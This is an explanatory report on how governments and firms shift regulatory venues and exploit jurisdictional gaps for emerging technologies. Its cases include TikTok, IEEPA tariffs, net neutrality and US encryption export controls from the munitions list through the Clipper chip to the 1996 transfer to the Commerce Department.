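# Venue shifting and jurisdictional arbitrage in the regulation of emerging technologies

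## What are venue shifting and jurisdictional arbitrage?

Governments usually regulate a new technology with laws they wrote for something else, and their choice of law can determine what people may do with the technology. In 1994 the US State Department let people freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with working encryption code printed in the back. It then ruled that a disk containing the same code was a munition, which nobody could export without a licence, even though anyone abroad could make the same disk by typing in the code from the book.

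Two practices exploit mismatches of this kind. *Venue shifting* means moving a decision from one venue to another that is expected to decide differently. A venue is an institution with authority to decide a policy question, such as an agency, a legislature, a court or an international body. This definition of a venue comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, and *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting* (Yue and Wang, 2023) applies it to young industries. *Jurisdictional arbitrage* means arranging where or how one carries out an activity so that a lighter set of rules applies to it. A venue shifter wants a new decision, which will bind everyone it covers, whereas an arbitrageur leaves the rules unchanged and rearranges only its own affairs.

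Uber, the ride-hailing company, did both. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, points out that the company could credibly argue that its drivers were independent contractors, so it designed its relationship with them to fit that category and didn't try to change employment law. Taxi rules differed from city to city but mostly prohibited Uber's business, so there the company needed new law. Ride-hailing firms got much of it from state governments. By 2020, according to Yue and Wang, more than 90% of US states had enacted laws that nullified local rules on the industry.

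### Four moves

Legislatures and presidents usually make the decision to move regulation of a technology to another agency. They do so when the current agency has conflicting duties, lacks expertise or keeps reaching results they dislike. Firms can only lobby for the change. In 1974, for example, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety, and gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The basic statute on atomic energy stayed in force, but different people now applied it under different instructions.

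Reclassification changes a thing's legal category, and so which legal regime applies to it. A legal regime is a body of law with its own purpose, decision-maker, procedure and penalties, such as export control or consumer protection. Firms often reclassify products by changing their design. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the example of Chrysler, which designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck and so avoided the stricter environmental requirements on passenger cars.

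Governments reclassify their own acts for much the same reason. The US Clean Air Act sends challenges to nationally applicable decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency to one appeals court in Washington, and challenges to regional decisions to the appeals court for the region. The agency could move challenges to a seemingly regional decision to Washington by declaring that the decision rested on a finding of nationwide scope. This gave it some power to pick its judges, which the Supreme Court reduced in 2025. In *Executive Branch Forum Shopping*, Mead finds that agencies have the same opportunity wherever Congress makes the reviewing court depend on the form of a decision, since an agency can often choose between writing a general rule and deciding a single case.

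Campaigners and companies that lose at one level of government typically appeal to another, higher or lower. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas in November 2014, and the state government overturned the ban six months later. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government cancels or bars the rules of a lower one. The drone industry later lobbied states to preempt city bans.

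People who speak of arbitrage usually mean relocation, and firms relocate more than anyone else. Pollman describes three cases. In the first two, only legal arrangements changed. Before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program, faced litigation in the Netherlands and sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Amazon physically moved its drone research to the Canadian border and the United Kingdom when US testing permits were slow to arrive. Governments respond to relocation with market-access rules, which bind any firm that sells or operates in a territory, wherever it is based, so moving achieves little unless the firm also gives up its customers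 there.

### Where the ideas come from

Baumgartner and Jones developed the idea of venue shifting in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), with nuclear power as one of their main cases. American opponents of the industry could not persuade national policymakers to halt reactor construction. They had more success when they organised local protests and pressed state and local governments to delay or block individual plants. Baumgartner and Jones attributed the decline of the civilian nuclear industry in the United States to venue shifting, which a federal system makes possible because it has many policy centres with overlapping powers.

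A second venue can decide differently on the same facts partly because it serves different people. A town council answers to a small electorate whose members, as Yue and Wang note, tend to agree with one another, so strong local feeling against a technology easily becomes a restriction. A state legislature answers to many towns, including those that hope for the jobs the technology would bring.

Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, accepted the basic theory but found that groups campaigning to protect Canadian forests chose venues with less calculation than it can suggest. Their choices were more experimental than strategic. They also picked venues that suited their organisation's needs and identity, and changed venue when they came to understand the problem differently. The groups in British Columbia fought in local and provincial venues for decades.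 They slowly concluded that demand for wood products caused deforestation more than supply did, and international venues then made more sense to them.

Young industries are often good at venue shifting, which is surprising if learning takes that long. Fracking, ride-hailing and e-cigarette companies all used the strategy early and well. Yue and Wang, who tested their explanation on drone lobbying, argue that newcomers learn from what has already happened to others. For example, if a state has recently struck down city rules on e-cigarettes, the next industry can learn to take its own complaints about city rules to that state.

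States also shift venues by moving an issue from one treaty regime to another. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, calls this "regime shifting". The standard example is TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Developing countries and allied non-governmental organisations disliked many of its provisions but were unlikely to get them rewritten in a trade forum. They therefore took the subject to bodies concerned with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose mandates were closer to their interests. Some of these bodies negotiated new treaties, while others reinterpreted existing agreements or issued non-binding declarations. This reopened disputes over terms that had seemed settled.

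The literature on arbitrage developed separately, in finance. Murray (2025), in *White shoes in gray areas*, dates the common use of the term "regulatory arbitrage" to 1980s writing on financial regulation, and Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to debates about offshore banking in the era of deregulation. Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, commentators have applied the term to so many kinds of conduct that they barely agree on what it covers. Murray objects that using it for every kind of legal avoidance in history encourages the belief that all regulation is futile.

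Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines the practice more narrowly, as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's example is a company that would do best to incorporate in Delaware, where the law keeps down the cost of supervising managers, but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Its business is the same in either place. Choosing Bermuda makes sense as long as the company saves more in regulatory costs than it loses by using a more awkward structure.

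Most firms forgo some of these savings, which Fleischer attributes to several constraints. Anti-avoidance provisions let a court judge a deal by its substance rather than its form. Restructuring costs money. Aggressive schemes use up political goodwill that a company may need later. Lawyers also have their reputations and consciences to consider, though Fleischer thought these two constraints might be almost trivial in practice.

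Ordinary arbitrage tends to eliminate the price gap it exploits, because a trader who buys copper where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive pushes the two prices together. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage does not close the gap it exploits. A company that incorporates in Bermuda does not change Delaware's law or the American tax code, so other companies can do the same until a lawmaker closes the gap.

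Whether any of this is lawful depends on the old distinction between avoidance, which stays within the letter of a rule, and evasion, which breaks it. In 1996 the legal scholar Leo Katz used the word "avoision" for conduct that is hard to classify as either. Later writers use the word more specifically, for conduct that complies with a rule's letter but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues turn this definition into three tests: the conduct must be lawful under the text, work against the law's purpose, and bring the firm some real benefit over plain compliance. The second test is the hardest to apply, because legislatures often want several things from one statute, and a firm accused of defeating one purpose can usually claim to be serving another.

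### How firms choose a regulator

Coen, Guidi and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of regulatory venue shopping*, surveyed 243 medium-sized and large firms in 29 European countries. They found that the firms could tell where the power to decide lay and concentrated their efforts there, usually at the national level. This differs from the constant search for a softer regulator that examples like Kazaa's suggest. The firms approached several regulators when an issue was prominent, highly technical and costly to lose. Firms in sectors with strong international competition also dealt with more regulators than others did, to reduce their uncertainty across several markets.

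The survey covered energy, telecommunications, railways, airlines and post. These are old industries with established regulators, so firms knew which authorities to approach. A new technology is often prominent, technical and expensive, and it may be unclear who has authority over it. If the survey's logic holds outside these five sectors, venue shopping should be more common with new technologies.

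A lobby group's choice of venue affects its chances of success. Cencig estimated lobby groups' positions from the wording of their submissions to EU consultations, then measured how much each group had gained. Groups that targeted the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator, were significantly less likely to get what they wanted than groups that targeted the European Commission.

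### Why new technologies invite these moves

Everyone knows which office has jurisdiction over an established industry, but Yue and Wang observe that several may claim jurisdiction over a new one, and that none of them has a record of decisions that would make a challenge look hopeless. A firm that dislikes one office's answer can plausibly say that it asked the wrong office.

New products also tend to offer several legal hooks, meaning facts that bring a technology under a law. A drone flies, so it falls under aviation law. It may carry a camera over someone's garden, which raises privacy concerns, and the Federal Aviation Administration said in 2018 that privacy is traditionally a matter for states and localities. It emits radio signals, which telecommunications law covers, and if it is imported, customs and trade law apply. Each hook brings in a different decision-maker with a different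 idea of what the problem is. An official who wants to act will use whichever hook is available, even if it isn't the best fit for the public's actual worry.

Definitions also become outdated. American copyright law once had an exception for music from "coin-operated machines", which lawmakers intended for the operators of penny arcades, but the wording also covered the jukeboxes of the 1920s. Much later Pandora, an internet radio company, bought an ordinary broadcasting station so that it could count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties. The statute did not forbid the purchase, and its drafters had not imagined one. Threshold rules, which apply only above a stated number such as a key length or an amount of computing power, show this weakness clearly because the number stays fixed while the technology changes. Until someone amends the rule, engineers know exactly where it stops applying.

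### The case for and against

A new technology may fall under an institution that has no competence in it, or one too close to the industry, and the people affected may have no remedy except to take the issue to another institution. The Atomic Energy Commission's double role is an example of the second problem. TRIPS is a milder example of the first, because a trade forum settled questions about medicines and seeds that health and farming bodies understood better. Kristelia García, whose work Pollman cites, defends even arbitrage, arguing that it can spur innovation or alert Congress that a statute treats similar businesses differently, and that society may sometimes gain on balance.

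Fleischer criticizes regulatory arbitrage as the means by which "the rich, sophisticated, well-advised, and politically connected" escape burdens that others bear. The burdens then fall on those who cannot restructure, and because the planning happens out of sight, nobody is held accountable for the result. Murray adds that arbitrage weakens a society's ability to manage shared risks. With venue shifting, a dispute that can always move to another forum may never end, the law becomes inconsistent, and the party with the smaller budget runs out of money first.

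The complaint about wealth fits arbitrage better than it fits venue shifting. The well-known cases of arbitrage involve Apple, Facebook and Uber, while the studies that established venue shifting are mostly about weaker parties who had already lost in the main venue: anti-nuclear campaigners, forest groups and developing countries. Industry has since learned to shift venues too, and even small firms can do so by pooling their money in a trade association. But a bill in a state legislature has sponsors and a recorded vote, and opponents can show up to fight it. When a firm achieves a reclassification through its own design decisions, there is no public proceeding where opponents can object.

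Governments deserve more suspicion than firms when they choose the venue that reviews their own conduct. Mead accepts that plaintiffs shop for courts and thinks some of this is worth tolerating, because the alternative would force people to litigate far from home at great expense. An agency that picks its court can do more damage. It may cut the time limit for bringing a case from six years to 30 or 60 days, or confine a question to a single court, so that one early loss settles the matter for everyone. In 2025, after the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act must sue in the district where they are held, the Department of Homeland Security moved detainees out of districts where judges had issued protective orders and into one where a judge had declined to. Mead wants Congress to consider this risk when it writes statutes that assign cases to courts, and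 to prefer clear rules that don't let an agency change the court by changing how it acts.

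## What changes when a technology is moved under a different body of law?

When a government moves a technology to another legal regime, it changes what it has to prove and how easily a court can reverse its decision, even if its concern about the technology stays the same. The table compares seven US regimes on both points.

| Regime | Legal hook | Who decides | Required finding | Public comment | Court review | Penalty | Reach abroad |
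|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Goods, software or know-how leave the country or reach a foreign national | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, with other departments | A control serves national security or foreign policy | Not required for most rules | Very limited | Fines, prison, loss of export privileges | Follows items to later buyers; covers some foreign goods made with US technology |
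| Tariffs and trade remedies | Goods enter the country | President or Commerce Department, usually after an investigation | Varies: harm to an industry, unfair foreign practices or a security threat | Usually, often with hearings | Court of International Trade | Importer pays a duty | Only goods bound for the US |
| Foreign-investment review | A foreign buyer gains control of a US business, or a stake in a sensitive one | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS); the President can block a deal | Credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security | None; proceedings are confidential | Constitutional claims, but not the President's findings | Blocked or reversed deal; fines for breaking conditions | Foreign deals that include a US business |
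| Telecommunications equipment approval | A device emits radio signals | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Device meets technical limits and is not on the Covered List of security risks | Yes, for most rules | Federal appeals courts | No US sale; fines | Equipment from anywhere, if sold in the US |
| Government procurement | A federal agency buys or uses a product | Congress and the purchasing agencies | Product or supplier falls under a ban or fails the contract terms | Yes, for most general rules | Bid protests, including in the Court of Federal Claims | Lost contracts; damages for false claims | Any supplier that wants federal business |
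| Product safety | A consumer product is on sale | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Unreasonable risk of injury | Yes, for rules | Appeals courts, which look for substantial evidence | Recall, ban, fines | Imports and US sales |
| Consumer protection | A business deals with consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); states under their own laws | A deceptive or unfair practice | For rules, but not before a lawsuit | Full; the FTC must prove each case | Order to stop; fines mainly for breaking a rule or earlier order | Foreign firms with US customers |

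### How export control avoids the usual checks

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. *Forum Choices for Judicial Review of Federal Agency Rulemaking* (Mead, 2025) describes a long-standing presumption that Congress intends courts to review what agencies do. Suits normally begin in a district court unless a more specific statute sends them elsewhere.

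The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removes both requirements for most of what BIS does by exempting it from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) provisions on rulemaking and court review (Title 50 of the U.S. Code). BIS can therefore make a rule binding on the day it publishes it, and an exporter can't use the APA to ask a court to strike down the rule as arbitrary, a common objection to federal rules. Exporters still have a right to a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, and courts will still hear claims that a rule violates the Constitution or that officials acted plainly outside the statute.

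Congress kept a check for itself by requiring the President to notify one committee in each chamber, with reasons, before amending the export regulations. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which the 2018 law replaced, had a similar exemption, and the National Academies identified the 1979 law as the only major export-control statute that shielded the Commerce Department from ordinary court review. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* preserves a section of that law declaring that Congress wanted export rules to go through public comment where practicable. The 2018 exemption has no such declaration, although another part of the 2018 law requires comment before the government identifies "emerging" technologies for control.

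The exemption has a practical justification, because foreign buyers would stockpile if BIS announced a restriction three months ahead. But it also means that BIS often learns of mistakes only after a rule is in force and exporters have begun to cancel orders.

Before the FTC can impose an order on a company, it must show that one of the company's practices is deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The company can contest every element, and an order against it doesn't bind its competitors. For a first offence the FTC usually can't collect a fine unless the company also broke a specific rule or statute. But the FTC can act without a border crossing, a foreign buyer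 or a security threat.

An agency with several statutes to choose from can sometimes pick the court that will review its decision, through the power it cites as well as the form the decision takes. Mead notes that the federal appeals court in Washington has allowed this.

### TikTok under successive laws

The US government applied one regime after another to TikTok, mostly because its parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, and Chinese law can require ByteDance to assist intelligence work and give the Chinese government access to its data. The short-video app launched in 2017 and had more than 170 million American users, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

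President Trump first acted against TikTok under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. It lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions involving foreign property. In August 2020, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list prohibited dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The department's list barred app stores from distributing TikTok starting in late September, and barred companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic starting on 12 November.

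IEEPA was attractive because it let the government act quickly. The department published its list six weeks after the order, without a hearing or a vote in Congress. But Congress had amended the law in 1988 and 1994 so that presidents could not use it, "directly or indirectly", to stop the import or export of informational materials such as films, photographs and news. Three TikTok creators relied on this exception when they sued.

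The government replied that its list covered only deals between businesses and left users free to post. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the November prohibitions. According to ASIL Insights (2021), she looked at their effect, which would have been to stop Americans exchanging videos on the app, and found that the government was ignoring the word "indirectly". A judge in Washington had already blocked the app-store ban in September, and issued a second injunction in December.

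The government had also argued that the court could not review the list. It was partly right about the President, because he is not an agency and nobody could challenge his executive order under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the Commerce Department is an agency, and Beetlestone held that its list could be challenged. If the department had acted under the Export Control Reform Act, the creators could not have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, though an export law would not have suited a foreign app well.

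Eight days after the first order, Trump issued a second, under foreign-investment law, requiring ByteDance to give up the property and data behind TikTok's American operations. The order was based on ByteDance's earlier purchase of Musical.ly, another video app. Foreign-investment law deals with ownership directly, and IEEPA's exception for informational materials does not apply to it. It also gave officials something to bargain with. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the appeals court suspended the case so that the new Biden administration could review the matter and negotiate.

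Talks on a security agreement lasted through 2021 and 2022, until officials decided that ByteDance's proposal did not do enough to reduce the risk. The government had avoided another defeat in court, but more than two years after the order, ByteDance still owned the app.

In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices. A government runs little legal risk when it decides what its own staff may install, but such a ban does not apply to other people's phones.

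In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless the app was free of Chinese control. The Act named ByteDance and TikTok, which removed the doubt about legal authority that had defeated the 2020 orders. But it also limited the executive branch's discretion by fixing the deadline, allowing a single extension of up to 90 days, and defining what counted as a sale. For a sale to qualify, the President had to determine that the app was no longer under a foreign adversary's control and that no operational relationship with its former owner remained, including any cooperation over the recommendation algorithm.

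TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without dissent on 17 January 2025. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that the Act was aimed at data collection, not at what people said on the app. It therefore applied an intermediate test, which required the Act only to further an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok contended that China was unlikely to take data through the app because it had better methods. The Court replied that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and that a reasonable inference from substantial evidence was enough. It relied on the public record, not the classified evidence, and stressed that its holding was narrow.

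The government now had a valid law, but the incoming Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version* reports five postponements, although the Act allowed only one. App stores and hosting companies had to rely on the administration's assurances that it would not seek penalties. If the ban had come from an agency rule, the administration would have had to repeal or amend the rule, and opponents could have sued. Finding someone with standing to challenge a decision not to enforce a law is much harder.

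The sale closed on 22 January 2026. *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026) reports that the technology company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance's share was deliberately kept below the Act's threshold, which treats a company as foreign-controlled if owners based in an adversary country hold at least 20% of it. The Act also requires cooperation over the algorithm to end, but it sets no numerical threshold for that. TikTok said that Oracle and its partners would retrain the algorithm on American users' data, and the Act left the President to decide whether the new arrangement was good enough.

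The deal also affected the law that bans TikTok from government devices, along with any successor from ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "owned" refers to a controlling stake, so federal employees could use the new TikTok. This reading of one word narrowed the ban without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that the statute names TikTok, that ByteDance still owns nearly a fifth of the new TikTok, and that users never had to download a different app.

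The government was meanwhile pursuing TikTok under consumer protection law. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the company on the FTC's behalf for collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' permission, in breach of a children's privacy statute and a 2019 agreement with the government. The government had to allege particular violations and be ready to prove them, but the case didn't depend on who owned the app or on predictions about what China might do. In August 2026 TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay up to $400 million, subject to court approval and without admitting wrongdoing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that $100 million of this is due only after the court ends the 2019 agreement, so to collect the full amount the government would have to give up an order that already restricted the company.

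### Do courts stop agencies from stretching old laws?

The 2020 TikTok orders failed because Congress had written an exception that covered them. Old statutes often don't mention a new technology, so a court has to decide how far their general words extend. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Jody Freeman and David Spence, 2014) examines this problem through the Environmental Protection Agency, which was applying the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which was applying a 1930s statute to modern electricity markets. Both agencies had to work with ageing laws because Congress was too divided to update them.

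Freeman and Spence found that these agencies moved cautiously because they expected reactions from courts, Congress and the White House. They argued that agencies are better placed than judges to adapt an old statute, and that courts should not become more suspicious of agencies just because Congress has stopped legislating.

The Supreme Court has since become more suspicious of broad claims of agency power. Under its "major questions" doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine against one of the policies that Freeman and Spence had in mind, holding that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide shift away from coal.

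*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed the rule for ordinary cases too, by ending *Chevron* deference, the forty-year practice in which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The case arose when herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

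The change makes it harder for agencies to reclassify a technology back and forth. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, which let it impose net neutrality rules on internet providers. It reversed the classification in 2018 and restored it in 2024. An appeals court had upheld the first two decisions, largely by deferring to the FCC. In January 2025 a different appeals court applied *Loper Bright*, decided that broadband was an "information service", and struck down the 2024 order. A later commission can no longer change the classification simply by offering another reasonable reading of the statute.

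An old statute can apply to a new product if its wording covers that product. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to some kits for assembling guns at home. Congress could hardly have foreseen such kits, but the Act covered weapons that could readily be made to fire.

Trump's tariffs tested IEEPA again, with far more money at stake. In 2025 the President declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the law to impose duties of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Congress has passed several tariff statutes that come with limits. One caps a temporary surcharge at 15% for 150 days, and another requires an International Trade Commission investigation with public hearings. The President avoided these conditions by relying on IEEPA.

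In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the power to "regulate" importation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not include the power to tax it. They noted that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years, and that Congress mentions duties expressly when it means to allow them. A president can still use the act to block imports or prohibit transactions, but not to charge duties. The opinion also cites the Constitution's ban on taxing exports, which matters for the payments the government has sought in return for licences to export AI chips.

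The challenge to the tariffs nearly failed because of the choice of court. Two small businesses had sued in the district court in Washington and won. The Supreme Court agreed with them about the tariffs but ordered their case dismissed, because the Court of International Trade has exclusive jurisdiction over suits that arise from tariff laws. The ruling took effect through a parallel case that five other businesses and 12 states had brought in the trade court.

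Courts still defer more to security decisions, but mainly on the facts. They rarely question whether a threat is real, and in the TikTok case the Supreme Court accepted a prediction about what China might do. They defer much less on whether a statute grants the power being used. Beetlestone made this distinction in 2020, calling the decision to declare an emergency largely political but saying that courts could check whether the measures that followed were lawful. The Fifth Circuit made the same distinction in November 2024, after the Treasury had used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The court accepted that North Korean hackers used the service, but held that self-executing code which nobody can own or alter is not foreign "property".

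Courts limit their deference to agencies even on questions of fact. In 2021 a judge suspended the Defense Department's listing of Xiaomi, a phone maker, as a Chinese military company because the department's evidence was too weak.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues refused to exempt emergency laws or foreign affairs from the doctrine, at least for tariffs. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority did not rely on the doctrine because they thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

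*Loper Bright* probably has the least effect on export controls. The Court based its decision on the section of the Administrative Procedure Act that requires judges to decide questions of law, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from that section. An administration that expects judges to reject a novel reading of a consumer or communications statute therefore has a reason to look for authority in export-control law instead.

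## Did moving encryption from one legal regime to another make the controls last?

Decades before restricting AI chips, the US government used export law to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 most encryption was on the State Department's munitions list. President Clinton then moved it to the Commerce Department's regime for civilian goods with military uses, where strict controls lasted about three more years. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers, and no later administration has brought the old limits back.

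### Why export law governed encryption

Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside armies and foreign ministries needed strong encryption. Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* traces half a century of regulatory fights to when businesses began to see the value of networked computers and academics began to study cryptography seriously. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher developed at IBM, for its own sensitive but unclassified data. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key and is essential to internet commerce.

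The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, first tried to restrain cryptography research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering institute that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application.

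Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the NSA's effort to restrict the publication of research a dramatic failure. The NSA had hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. Officials soon realised, however, that they could still control which products people used, even if they couldn't control publication.

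The United States had two export control regimes. The State Department licensed munitions one sale at a time, and the exporter had to name the actual customer. This suited tanks better than software, which companies sell through resellers who may not know the buyers or may not want to identify them. Approval took weeks or months. The State Department could also block a sale even if the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere, because it had no duty to consider whether a refusal would achieve anything. The Commerce Department's regime for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, was less strict. It relied on broad permissions for types of product and destination, and it took account of foreign availability, the extent to which buyers could get an item from suppliers the controls did not cover.

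Officials chose between the regimes by asking whether a product was military, which is hard to determine for encryption. They tried to separate military ciphers from civilian ones by strength, but Diffie and Landau object that a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message.

Export law also affected what Americans could buy at home. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and developing separate versions for domestic and foreign markets was expensive, particularly when the two had to work together. Selling a stronger version at home also made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere. According to Diffie and Landau, nobody made a serious effort to have Congress regulate encryption inside the United States. Export controls gave the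 government much of the same result without a vote on domestic regulation.

### The 40-bit allowance and the Clipper chip

COCOM, the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* notes that most members followed COCOM's rules but the United States kept its own. American companies were then under tighter restrictions than many of their competitors.

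In 1992, the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and a longer key takes longer to guess. Neither side can have liked the compromise much. A personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month, so the encryption was too weak to protect personnel records or product plans. But even weak encryption would have obstructed the NSA if widely used, because interception equipment must record or discard each message within a fraction of a second.

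Companies designed products to fit the export limit exactly. In 1996 Lotus gave the export version of its Notes software a 64-bit key, but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while a criminal or a foreign government had to guess all 64.

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to get permanent access to encrypted calls with the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split in two, giving one half to each of two agencies. The chip attached a short identifying field to every conversation, so investigators with legal authority could request both halves of the key and decrypt the call. The administration again avoided a vote in Congress by making the system a voluntary federal standard, and it hoped that government purchases would create a market.

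Few people bought Clipper phones. Customers had little reason to pay for a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and foreign customers had even less. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access. The chip checked the identifying field with a 16-bit number, so a user could produce a false field that passed the check after about 65,000 tries.

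### What the 1996 transfer changed

Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996, and the Commerce Department put it into effect on 30 December through a rule in the Federal Register (1996). Encryption designed for military use stayed on the munitions list, while all other encryption moved to the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

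After the transfer to the Commerce Department, the order and the rule kept most of the department's milder rules from applying to encryption.

| | Munitions list | Ordinary dual-use rules | Encryption after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Not considered | Considered | Excluded by presidential order |
| Software already public | Licence needed for a disk, but not for a book | No licence | Licence needed for a disk, but not for a book |
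| Foreign product with a small US component | Controlled | Free below a set share of US content | Controlled at any share, with some exceptions after review |
| Usual form of permission | A licence for each sale | Broad exceptions by product and destination | Exceptions tied to key length and key recovery; otherwise case by case |

The President justified excluding foreign availability by declaring that exports could harm national security even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that the facts were classified, so neither the public nor a court could examine them. This deprived exporters of the best argument the transfer would have given them.

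The government instead offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build or sell "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge or cooperation. An exporter had to submit a business and marketing plan with explicit milestones, then show progress every six months to renew its permission. The Commerce Department estimated that each plan would take 40 hours to prepare. The offer expired at the end of 1998.

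Export control had become a way to make companies build surveillance features. To sell a 56-bit product in Germany, a company had to help create a key-storage system that no statute required. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, saw the offer as another version of the Clipper chip. Its *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) warned that the offer would set up worldwide surveillance without privacy safeguards, and that international communications would stay vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers still had to follow export rules.

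The department described the transfer as maintaining "a continuity of controls". State Department licensing staff moved to the Commerce Department along with the products, and Diffie and Landau observe that this made the change seem more one of form than of substance. The Justice Department also gained a role in reviewing licences, and officials began to talk more about criminals and less about foreign armies.

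The legal basis was weaker than it looked. The Export Administration Act had expired in August 1994, and the President was keeping its regulations in force under IEEPA, an emergency law that later presidents used against TikTok and to impose tariffs. The Commerce Department put the encryption rule into effect on the day it was published and took comments afterwards, relying on an exemption for rules involving military and foreign affairs.

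### Books, scanners and foreign engineers

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, until prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suggest this may explain why it dropped the case.

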